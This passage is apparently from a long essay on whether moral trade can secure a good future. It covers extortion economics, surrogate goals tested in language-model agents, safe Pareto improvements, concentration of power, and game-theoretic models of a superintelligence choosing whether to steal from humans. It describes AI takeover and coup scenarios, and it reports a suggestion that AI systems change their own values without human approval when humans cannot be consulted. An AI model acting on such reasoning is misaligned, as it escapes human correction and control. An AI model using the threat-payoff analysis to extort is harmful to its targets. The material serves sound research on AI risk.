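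The law has trouble drawing the line for similar reasons. Threats of violence are an easy case, because violence is itself a crime and a court need not ask what the speaker would otherwise have done. Courts can also set aside a contract that someone signed under duress, with no reasonable alternative. Blackmail is more puzzling, because it is often lawful to publish an embarrassing truth and lawful to ask for money, but a crime to ask for money in return for silence. MacAskill points out that the law also tolerates some kinds of pressure. Bob may ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. Legal systems have not yet found a rule that excludes all threats to destroy value, and MacAskill takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

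### How a threat pays

Suppose Bob owns ten galaxies, and Alice could fill a tenth of a galaxy with suffering animals. Bob thinks this would be as bad as losing all ten of his galaxies. Alice demands one galaxy in return for not doing so. If Bob believes her and looks only at the consequences, he will give her the galaxy.

Once Bob has refused, Alice has no reason to carry out the threat, since she would use up a tenth of a galaxy and gain nothing. She therefore needs a reputation for keeping her word or a way to bind herself in advance. If she can bind herself and Bob will give in with probability *p*, she gains one galaxy with probability *p* and loses a tenth of a galaxy with probability 1 − *p*. On average, she profits if *p* is above one in eleven. Threats could therefore be worth making even if targets refused nine times out of ten, although each refusal would lead to harm as bad, in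 Bob's view, as losing ten galaxies.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to stop doing something he values. MacAskill worries less about these threats to remove good things, because threatening to cause harm generally gives her more leverage for the same sacrifice. If she withheld a tenth of a galaxy that she would otherwise have used exactly as Bob wished, he would lose only a tenth of a galaxy's worth of good. MacAskill adds that people today have much less legal protection against someone who threatens to withhold a large benefit than against someone who threatens harm.

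### Why the minority is an easy target

Someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs can be threatened anywhere, including in galaxies that belong to the threatener, while a selfish person who wants one beautiful planet is vulnerable only there and can concentrate on defending it. If the correct view is impartial in this way, the people who hold it are unusually easy to threaten. If it also gives heavy weight to suffering, each threat is more powerful. Neither problem comes from the view being correct, since people who wrongly thought that every wilderness in the universe was sacred would be just as exposed.

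The minority may also be unable or unwilling to respond with threats of its own. Forethought suggests that people with the correct view may be less likely to threaten others. They may think extortion is wrong, and carrying out a threat would mean wasting resources or creating something bad. Even if they were willing, Alice might care about very little that they could affect.

The minority could therefore lose most of its resources without anyone carrying out a threat. Suppose trade has left it with 10 per cent of all resources. Ten groups then threaten it one after another, and each demands a fifth of whatever it still has. If the minority always gives in, it keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its holdings, which is about 1.1 per cent of all resources. A minority with a satiable view would still have enough if it needed only one solar system, but on a resource-hungry view it would lose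 nearly nine-tenths of the value it could have created.

### What executed threats would cost

MacAskill illustrates the danger by supposing that executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources. If the other 99 per cent goes to the best possible use, and goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98 per cent of the best. It loses one percentage point because the resources used for threats do no good and another because they do harm. If bads instead weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future is worth 99 − 100, or −1 per cent, which is worse than extinction.

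More generally, let *e* be the fraction of resources that executed threats use, and let *k* be the harm that each unit does, as a multiple of the good it could have done. The value of the future is then

*V* = (1 − *e*) − *ke*.

With *e* at 1 per cent, the future stops being mostly great once *k* exceeds 49 and becomes worse than extinction once *k* exceeds 99. Very rare threats could be just as damaging if they were severe enough. With *e* at 0.1 per cent and *k* at 1,000, the future would be slightly worse than extinction.

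These figures are optimistic because they assume that people put all the remaining resources to the best use. If a minority puts 10 per cent of resources to the best use and the rest of the universe has no value, threats that use 1 per cent of resources cancel everything the minority achieves once *k* reaches 10. The earlier reply that accidental harm is probably far less bad than the worst possible harm does not apply to threats, because Alice will look for the harm that Bob minds most for the resources it uses.

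Forethought works out when trade would lead to a mostly-great future according to different kinds of moral view, assuming that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of future resources. It then considers what would change if nobody carried out threats.

| The correct view | Some executed threats | No executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | mostly-great future likely | trade succeeds |
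| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | unlikely | trade succeeds |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, similar limit for bads | unlikely, with a value of zero at most | trade succeeds |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, no limit for bads or a much higher one | unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | trade succeeds |
| Unbounded above, bads not much heavier | uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is resource-compatible with others | trade falls short |
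| Unbounded above, bads much heavier | unlikely | trade falls short |

Threats change the result mainly on bounded views, where trade otherwise looks most promising. On unbounded views, trade usually fails even without threats because the minority cannot get enough resources, though threats could still turn a modestly good future into a terrible one.

The last column is too optimistic about separate aggregation. On those views, a small amount of suffering can ruin an otherwise excellent future whatever its cause, so people would have to prevent nearly all serious accidental harm as well. The middle column rests on an assumption about how common executed threats will be, which Forethought does not estimate. Forethought admits that it has not looked into the subject closely, despite its importance. It adds that little public writing exists, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish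 work that may make readers more likely to make threats. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter Forethought piece on the same essay, says that threats might be quite hard to prevent.

### Whether extortion would be rare

When Alice carries out a threat against Bob, she uses up resources, he suffers a harm he would have made concessions to avoid, and neither gets anything in return. Skilled negotiators should try to avoid this, as they would a war. Many groups would also worry about becoming targets, so they might agree to punish extortionists. If threateners then expected punishment and few concessions, most would stop.

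The weakness of this argument is that successful extortion wastes very little. Bob hands Alice a galaxy, and no animals suffer. Alice has no reason to give up a practice that works, and if she cares only about one well-defended planet, she has little to fear from other people's threats. She might therefore refuse to join an agreement that benefits everyone else.

Threats can also fail for the same reasons that negotiations end in war. Alice may not know how stubborn Bob is, and Bob may not know whether she is bluffing. Better information might only mean that threats succeed instead of being carried out, because Bob would attract more demands if he proved that he would give in.

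### Refusing to give in

Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in. If Alice believed he would stick to it, she would have nothing to gain by threatening him. In the example, he only has to convince her that the chance of his giving in is below one in eleven.

Bob will find it hard to stick to a policy of refusing to pay once Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat. He then loses one galaxy if he pays, but suffers harm as bad as losing ten if he refuses. If he judges each case by its consequences alone, he will pay, and Alice can predict this. MacAskill notes that some decision theories leave people more vulnerable to threats than others. A rigid rule against paying would protect Bob better than case-by-case judgement, just as a rigid rule about keeping promises would make him a better trading partner.

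Even a credible rule can fail if Alice learns of it too late. She may bind herself to a threat because she expects Bob to give in, and only then discover that he never does. His refusal then triggers the harm. The policy is still worthwhile for him if, for each threat carried out, it deters more than ten that would each have taken a galaxy from him. But if Alice and Bob both know that the first to commit has the advantage, they may race to commit, with the dangers described earlier.

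The policy also requires Bob to tell threats from offers. If he refuses every request for payment to stop a harm, he turns away people like Paul, who would have caused the harm anyway. If he makes exceptions for them, Alice has a reason to imitate them.

### Surrogate goals

Bob could also try to make threats against him harmless. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposes that agents add to their values a goal they would not otherwise care about, in the hope that threats will target this surrogate goal instead of what they originally valued.

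*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he withdraws from the local market. Bob has instructed the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

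For this to work, the harmless threat must cost Alice about as much as the harmful one, and she must believe that the agent cares about it. Even then, she has no reason to prefer it if both are equally effective. Bob could therefore make the agent care slightly more about burned money than about the advertisements. Alternatively, the agent could give in slightly less often to the harmful threat, but then Bob would face more real harm if Alice didn't understand the scheme and threatened his business anyway.

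In the animal case, Bob's agent would care as much about Alice wasting a tenth of a galaxy as about her filling it with suffering animals. If everyone used such goals successfully in MacAskill's example, executed threats would waste 1 per cent of resources but do no other damage. Even if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods, the value of the future would rise from −1 per cent to 99 per cent of the best possible.

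However, surrogate goals do not stop successful extortion. Alice collects payment as often as before, so she doesn't object to the scheme. A minority that gave in to ten demands in a row would still lose nearly nine-tenths of its resources. Bob must also avoid refusing more often once he knows that refusal is harmless, because Alice would then go back to threatening animals. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal has something to lose when it decides how hard to bargain.

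Private information creates another difficulty, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), he models a threatener, Alice, who knows better than her target, Bob, how much she would lose by carrying out each threat. For example, mistreating animals might anger bystanders, while burning money might not. If so, Bob's surrogate goal gives Alice a threat she would lose less by carrying out, and she may make more threats. Bob could correct for this by taking threats to burn money less seriously. But if Alice does not care about bystanders, she will then prefer to threaten the animals. Bob cannot choose the right correction without knowing which kind of threatener he faces.

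Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether models gave in equally often to both. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Dividing the task among three prompts worked much better. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat. Finally, the model made a decision on the rewritten scenario. The last prompt did not mention surrogate goals, so the model could not refuse merely because it knew the threat was harmless.

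Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well but had more side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also gave the models 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. The probability that a model would act to save the money changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-prompt method, depending on the model, and by about 9 points after fine-tuning.

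These results show that people can give a language model this behaviour without greatly changing its other behaviour. The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and the only choice they had was whether to give in. Surrogate goals also depend on a real threatener trusting the arrangement and switching to the harmless threat, and the experiments did not test either.

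### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a broader idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022 because people often cannot predict how a negotiation will go. Suppose you can decide whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. As *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains, the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and game theory does not settle this. But if each outcome of a new game is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old one, and the players have the same reasons for each choice as before, nobody needs to predict how they will play to prefer the new game.

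Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. She would never normally concede, because she always does better by swerving. Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement that each will write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving. The agreement specifies the real actions and payments for each pair of answers. The table lists the first driver's payoff first.

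| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes. The first receives 8 and gives her 3 of it, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and otherwise a payoff of 3 each, so each gets −2 on average.

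Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change does not affect whether a driver prefers to dare or swerve, given what the driver expects the other to do. Both should accept the agreement even if each is convinced that the other would have swerved.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of several sizes to see how often such improvements exist. Improvements were substantially more common when players could pay each other or give up some of their own payoff than under earlier methods. They also proved that if outsiders are willing to bet on the result, improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary. However, payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use. Because the payoffs were random, these results don't show how often improvements would be available in real cases of extortion.

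In the arrangement described earlier, AI systems keep their demands but limit the damage if those demands clash. DiGiovanni applies it to a case closer to extortion. One system demands 80 per cent of the influence over a more powerful successor's values and will set off a doomsday device if refused, while the other insists on an equal share. Under the arrangement, each would try to take over without using such a device. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible historical precedent.

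An improvement that benefits everyone may still fail if individuals would rather not take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their first choices lead to a bad result. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, Slot 2 is worth the reverse, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite, the meeting does not happen and both employers get 0. If both are willing to renegotiate, they can settle on Slot 3.

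DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers to use a program that can renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the example, that payoff is 1, so each employer does at least as well as if it had accepted the other's favourite slot. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the work, describes the guarantee as each player's least preferred trade outcome.

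A guarantee that no one does worse than their least preferred trade is valuable protection against disaster, but it may do little for a victim of extortion. If Alice demands all ten of Bob's galaxies, his least preferred trade may be to hand them over. The guarantee would protect him from anything worse, but he could still lose all ten.

The result also assumes that players can read each other's code exactly and that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni says in the agenda that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He also discusses a gap that Oesterheld identified in the case for these schemes. An arrangement may be better for everyone than their usual way of bargaining, but someone might do even better with a third approach. For instance, if Bob thought Alice would believe him,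 he might prefer a policy of never giving in over a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks there is a real chance that early mistakes will prevent this. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the surviving systems could never get permission to adopt surrogate goals. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

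### Enforceable bans

An effective ban would prevent both executed threats and successful extortion. Forethought is unsure whether all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or whether it would last. People who expected to profit from extortion might demand compensation for signing, which would itself be a kind of extortion. To distinguish threats from offers, the authorities would also have to work out what people would have done with no hope of payment.

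Inspectors could enforce a ban on harmful acts without judging motives, because they can see whether a cruel farm exists without knowing why someone built it. The ban would also stop people who sincerely want the meat, so a minority would probably have to compensate them, ideally through the single agreement suggested earlier, which would be made before space settlement. Enforcement would still be difficult in distant galaxies, where a farm could operate for millions of years before anyone in our galaxy learned of it.

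Such a ban would cover only the harms that lawmakers anticipated, so Alice could search for something that Bob hates and the law still allows. The minority could ask for a broader law against anything that offends someone's deepest values, but the majority might use the same law to forbid what the minority values most.

An incomplete ban could still help a great deal if it covered the worst harms. In MacAskill's example, threateners use 1 per cent of resources on harms that weigh 100 times as much as goods, and the future is worth −1 per cent of the best. If they used the same resources but had to switch to harms that weigh ten times as much as goods, the future would be worth 89 per cent of the best.

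## Whether power stays spread widely enough for trade

Every bargain described so far needs at least two parties who each control something the other wants. A ruler who controls everything has nobody to trade with, so the future depends on the ruler's values. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct view.

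But a small group is also more likely than a large one to contain an unusually high proportion of people with correct values. If chance alone decides who rules, the size of the group doesn't change the minority's expected share of power. A smaller group only makes that share more variable, so on this argument, concentrating power is harmful only if the added variability is harmful.

### One ruler or a thousand

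Suppose *n* rulers have equal shares of power, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of holding the correct view and acting on it. The minority's share of power then has a mean of 1 per cent and a variance of 0.0099/*n*. Let *f*(*m*) be the fraction of achievable value that a minority with share *m* secures after trade. If *f* is linear, the variance does not affect the expected value of the future. If *f* is strictly concave, each extra per cent of power adds less value than the one before, so a 1 per cent chance of total power is worth less than a guaranteed 1 per cent share.

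How much less depends on the terms of trade. The last three columns of the table give the expected value of the future, as a percentage of achievable value, for three versions of *f*. In the first, trade adds nothing. In the second, trade multiplies the minority's share by ten, up to the maximum, much as it did in the galaxy example with competing buyers. The third uses the best terms in the original galaxy example, where a minority needs only a thousandth of everything to reach 99.9 per cent of achievable value.

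| Rulers | Chance that at least one is right | Trade adds nothing | Tenfold gain | Best terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 10% | 99.9% |

With a tenfold gain, ten rulers do nearly as well on average as a thousand, although they still leave a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing. On the best terms, having many more than ten is worthwhile. More rulers are needed when the correct view is rarer. If one person in a million holds it, a random group of a thousand has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including anyone who does.

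The argument fails when *f* is linear, and *f* is nearly linear if people who hold the correct view and people who hold rival views all want as many resources as they can get, and want the same galaxies. Even then, more parties may help a little, because the minority is more likely to find one that wants something different.

The calculation also assumes that the rulers' errors are independent. If reflection would lead everyone to the correct view, one ruler would do as well as a million. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed something like this, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly-great future. Dispersion also adds nothing if the rulers are all right or all wrong together, as they might be if they all took moral advice from the same AI system.

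The result can reverse if some rulers want to cause harm. Suppose each ruler also has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to cause suffering, a thousandth of all resources is enough to bring either goods or bads to their limit, and the limit for bads is twice as high as the limit for goods. A single ruler then gives the future an expected value of −1 per cent. With a thousand rulers, at least one will almost certainly pursue each aim, and the expected value falls to about −100 per cent. On such a view, power should be widely spread only if something restrains the worst of those who have it.

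Real rulers are not a random sample of people, and those who struggle hardest for power may care less than average about what is good for everyone. If they are half as likely as others to hold the correct view, the future's expected value under a self-appointed ruler is 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This lower expected value counts against concentrating power even when *f* is linear. The assumption about rulers' character is a plausible guess, but nobody could test it directly without first knowing which view is correct.

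### Seizing power without supporters

Past rulers have needed many people to obey them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats them or their families risks a coup. Ordinary people can also protest or, as a last resort, revolt.

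AI could weaken all these checks. Autonomous weapons designed to obey orders would fire on a crowd if told to, and automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began. A small group that controlled such systems would need few human accomplices. Suppose a coup today requires 1,000 officials to keep quiet, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The plot then has about a 0.004 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI systems did all but ten of those jobs, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

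Real conspirators choose people they trust, so these figures exaggerate the present difficulty. But automation helps plotters even if every official is quite loyal to them, because they need the loyalty of fewer people. The danger also depends on whom the AI systems obey. Systems that refused unlawful orders would restore a check similar to the one soldiers provide when they refuse such orders, unless the plotters could replace or retrain the systems.

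### Losing leverage gradually

Ordinary people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by working, and firms then compete to sell them what they want. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this influence over what firms produce.

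States would change for a similar reason. Governments have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers to pay taxes and motivated citizens to fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers, and can give less attention to everyone else.

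The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. They still vote, but on matters they hardly understand. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Relative disempowerment would be enough to defeat the argument from trade, even though it might look like a golden age, because the minority's strength depends on its share of power.

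Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to protect people from the market, and voters may fail to keep governments honest, because a remedy in one part of society can move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. They propose some ways to slow this process, but conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

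Oil revenue is imperfect evidence for these claims. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, which a fully automated state would not. No state in history has been able to manage entirely without its people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slower progress would give people more time to secure their rights before they lost their leverage.

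A loss of human power also doesn't necessarily concentrate power. Power might pass to a few owners, but Kulveit and colleagues also stress that much of it could pass to AI systems. If millions of systems with different goals held it, trade could continue among them. The correct view would still have some influence if enough of those systems acted on it, even though humans had lost theirs.

### Inheriting the galaxies

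Some people could also become dominant just by saving. In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour complemented each other. When there were too few workers to use all the hammers, hammers became less valuable and labour became more valuable, so a rich family's savings tended to raise other people's wages.

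Full automation would remove this limit, because new machines could operate the new hammers. Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality would probably keep growing until the heirs of today's most patient and skilful AI investors owned every galaxy. Suppose one group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, and its holdings grow by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 4 per cent. The group will own half of all wealth after about 480 years, or after about 99 years if the rates are 10 and 5 per cent.

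These periods are long enough for a war, a revolution or a foolish heir to interrupt the process, as has often happened. AI advisers might make foolish heirs less likely to interrupt it by managing their money. But people may settle space before the process finishes. If whoever can pay for the first probes gets to claim the galaxies, a temporary lead in wealth could become permanent.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, quotes Trammell and Patel's view that a progressive global tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The tax would need to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever the tax was lowest. But it would give enormous sums to governments that no longer needed their citizens' work, which is the transfer of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

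Inequality would have to become extreme before it ended trade altogether. In the table above, a thousand equal owners did about as well as any larger number could, as long as one owner in a hundred held the correct view. But investors may be a poor sample, because people who became rich by backing the same few companies may also share many opinions, in which case their errors would not be independent.

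### A superintelligence that can trade or steal

The most extreme concentration of power would leave one AI system stronger than all of humanity. Many writers on AI risk expect such a system to take whatever it wants. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses simple games to argue that the system might often do better by showing restraint. The AI in these games gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, which is its goal, and humans own the zinc.

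In the first game, governments can still punish theft. The AI prefers stealing to buying, but prefers buying to being caught and fined. It will therefore buy the zinc if the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if enforcing the law would hurt humans less than putting up with the theft. If enforcement would hurt them more, the AI knows they will do nothing, so it steals.

In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but rival AIs control other areas and humans can move some of their production there. The AI can steal everything now or take a smaller amount in every period. Let *S* be what it gains in the first period from stealing everything, *s* what it gains in each later period once people have fled, and *T* what it gains in each period if it limits itself. It values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. Restraint is worth *T*/(1 − *d*) in total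 and stealing is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*), so restraint pays if

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the AI limits itself when *d* is at least 0.5. An AI that chose once a year and discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would easily meet this condition.

The third game removes the rivals, so people have nowhere to go. The condition stays the same, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so future thefts bring in less. Thompson builds on the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. A ruler who expects to stay in power does better by taxing people than by ruining them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and thinks it might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage production.

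In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of future taxes cannot restrain it. Humans respond by producing only enough for themselves. The AI can then ignore them or pay them in advance to produce zinc. If it gains *E* from trade and *I* from ignoring them, it pays in advance when it values the later period at least *I*/*E* times as much as the present, which is 0.8 times when *E* is 50 and *I* is 40. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and that the AI cares little about the future.

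These results depend on assumed rankings of payoffs. The crucial assumption is that *T* exceeds *s*, meaning the AI gains more in the long run from humans who keep working than from humans it has robbed. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at making zinc might still leave that work to them and use its own time on something more valuable. But people also occupy land and use energy. If the AI could seize those and earn 70 in every later period with its own machines, *s* would be 70 and *T* still 60. The AI would then gain more from stealing both now and later, so even a patient AI would steal. Kulveit and colleagues expect this situation if human labour loses its value. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that people might pay it not to harm them. That works only if they have something it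 wants and it cannot take the payment by force.

The model gives more reason to expect survival than trade. In the second and third games, the AI takes as much as it can without discouraging people from working, which leaves a minority little to bargain with. A minority with a resource-hungry view mainly hoped to obtain distant galaxies, but people produce nothing there that they could withhold. A rational autocrat might feed everyone well for a billion years and still use every other galaxy for its own goals.

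### Why power might stay dispersed

Thompson's hardest cases assume that no one can resist the AI. Barnett thinks it more likely that no single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with their own goals to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to take jobs and trade their work for property. Both sides could benefit, since specialisation and large-scale production create gains that theft would destroy.

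This better fits a world in which many AI systems of similar strength appear at about the same time. Each would then have reason to defend property rights, because a rule that let it rob humans might also let a stronger system rob it. If one system or company were far ahead, it would have no such reason. Peaceful trade also does not by itself keep power widely spread. Even in Barnett's world, people could trade profitably with AI systems every year while their share of all wealth fell steadily.

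Distance may do more to preserve the division of power. Once the expansion of the universe protects the owners of distant galaxies from one another, the division that existed when the settlers departed will last, whether it was broad or narrow. The minority therefore needs power to stay widely spread only until the settlers have left.

### Values that only grow

Competition may also concentrate power that starts out widely spread. People who spend some of their resources on pleasure, beauty or care for the weak have less left for growth than people who spend everything on it. Over a long enough period, the second group might come to own nearly everything.

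The usual reply is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy is winning and use the resources they gain for their own goals later. A utilitarian who competes with a paperclip-maker can gather resources just as fast, build the same defences and put off creating happy minds until the competition is over. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Humans don't have to work as well as machines for it to hold, because AI systems could do the work on behalf of people's values. The assumption also covers the wasteful races discussed earlier, as they harm both sides about equally and both would prefer an agreement to avoid them.

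The reply fails if the winning strategy uses up the resources that good people are competing for. Some agents might want only to expand as fast as possible. They might burn most of each galaxy they reach to send their next ships out at 99 per cent of the speed of light instead of 98 per cent. Ignoring the expansion of space, those ships would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 10 million years before their rivals. A utilitarian could do the same, but would have to destroy galaxy after galaxy that could have been home to happy minds. A paperclip-maker has the same problem and would gladly agree to a slower race. The expanders would refuse, because they have no other use for the galaxies they burn.

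Good values might also be a handicap in more ordinary ways. People who refuse to lie or to exploit digital workers give up some profitable opportunities. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have more to defend, and people who stop to reflect may act later than their rivals. Waiting until after the competition to spend on their values doesn't remove these handicaps, because acting well during the competition requires these sacrifices.

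How much this matters depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. If a few resources are enough to hold a galaxy, the expanders can take only what they reach first. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that defence is easy, and that otherwise the expanders take everything. The others would then lose a fifth of their resources on average, not counting the galaxies the expanders reach first. Even if the expanders took everything, their lives might have some value, though it could be negative. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any sufficiently intelligent agent might be conscious.

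People could try to prevent anyone from creating such agents, but they would have to monitor who was building what, across great distances and for a very long time. Anyone strong enough to do this might also be strong enough to rule everyone else. A similar problem arises if a small group could build a weapon that could destroy everything, and some people defend a monopoly of power for this reason. Their argument supports strict control of a few dangerous technologies more clearly than it supports a single ruler. A single ruler would remove the danger from rivals, but everything would then depend on that ruler having the correct values.

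### What a majority can forbid

Even a society that keeps power widely spread can stop the minority from using its share. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things it values little but a minority values highly. Will MacAskill compares this with most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could see as bans on the best goods that money can buy. The comparison is debatable, since a hedonist must also count addiction and damage to health, but it shows that a majority can outlaw an intense experience without having to compensate the people who value it.

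A ban can be worse for the minority than a loss of resources. Suppose the minority has 10 per cent of the votes and owns 100 of 1,000 galaxies. On the correct view, the best use of a galaxy involves a practice that the majority mildly dislikes, and the best alternative without it is worth a hundredth as much. The majority would give up no more than one galaxy to stop the practice. If the majority votes for a ban, the minority's share of achievable value falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

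In theory, the minority could still offer the majority two galaxies in exchange for permission. This would leave the minority with 9.8 per cent of achievable value and the majority better off than under the ban. But the majority could demand almost 99 galaxies, and a later majority could restore the ban after the minority had handed over its galaxies. Voters may also not be bargaining at all. Forethought notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to a social group, and such voters gain little from a better offer.

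Majority rule also reverses the argument for having many rulers when each is unlikely to be right. If each ruler has a 1 per cent chance of being right and the majority decides everything, three rulers will choose correctly only about 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single ruler. With thousands of rulers, the chance is close to zero. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, adding rulers helps: three are right 65 per cent of the time, and 101 about 98 per cent. Voting can therefore work well on questions that most people tend to get right, but it works badly for deciding how to use every galaxy when the correct view is rare. Forethought similarly distinguishes procedures that give people what they want from procedures that combine their best guesses about what is right.

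A system of vetoes would let the minority block new bans on what it values. It would also let anyone who runs a cruel farm block a law against cruelty. If the veto covered projects as well as laws, any group could stop the minority's project or demand something in return for allowing it. If each of 100 groups independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing every offer, the project would go ahead only about 37 per cent of the time.

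Divided property avoids this by letting each group decide how to use its own share. The minority can then act on its view without persuading anyone, and can trade for more galaxies if others want something it has. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it gives a small minority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Little, unless it can buy votes or persuade people | The majority can ban the best uses of resources |
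| Vetoes | Protection against new bans | Any group can block reforms or demand payment |
| Divided property | Free use of its own share, and something to trade | Owners can do terrible things with theirs |

On a resource-hungry view that gives little weight to suffering, divided property is clearly the best of the three. On a view that gives suffering heavy weight, it could be disastrous without some laws that apply everywhere. The two sides could combine divided property with such laws by dividing the galaxies and agreeing on a short list of forbidden harms, such as torture, which only a near-unanimous vote could extend. This rule would stop a bare majority from banning the minority's favourite practice, but it would also make any gaps in the list harder to close.

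## Moral parliaments as a model for compromise

Philosophers have also used votes, bargains and property rights to work out how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Some of their answers treat the theories as parties that must reach a compromise. These models let us calculate how much a theory with little support would get, and check which results would hold between real groups.

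### Acting without knowing which theory is true

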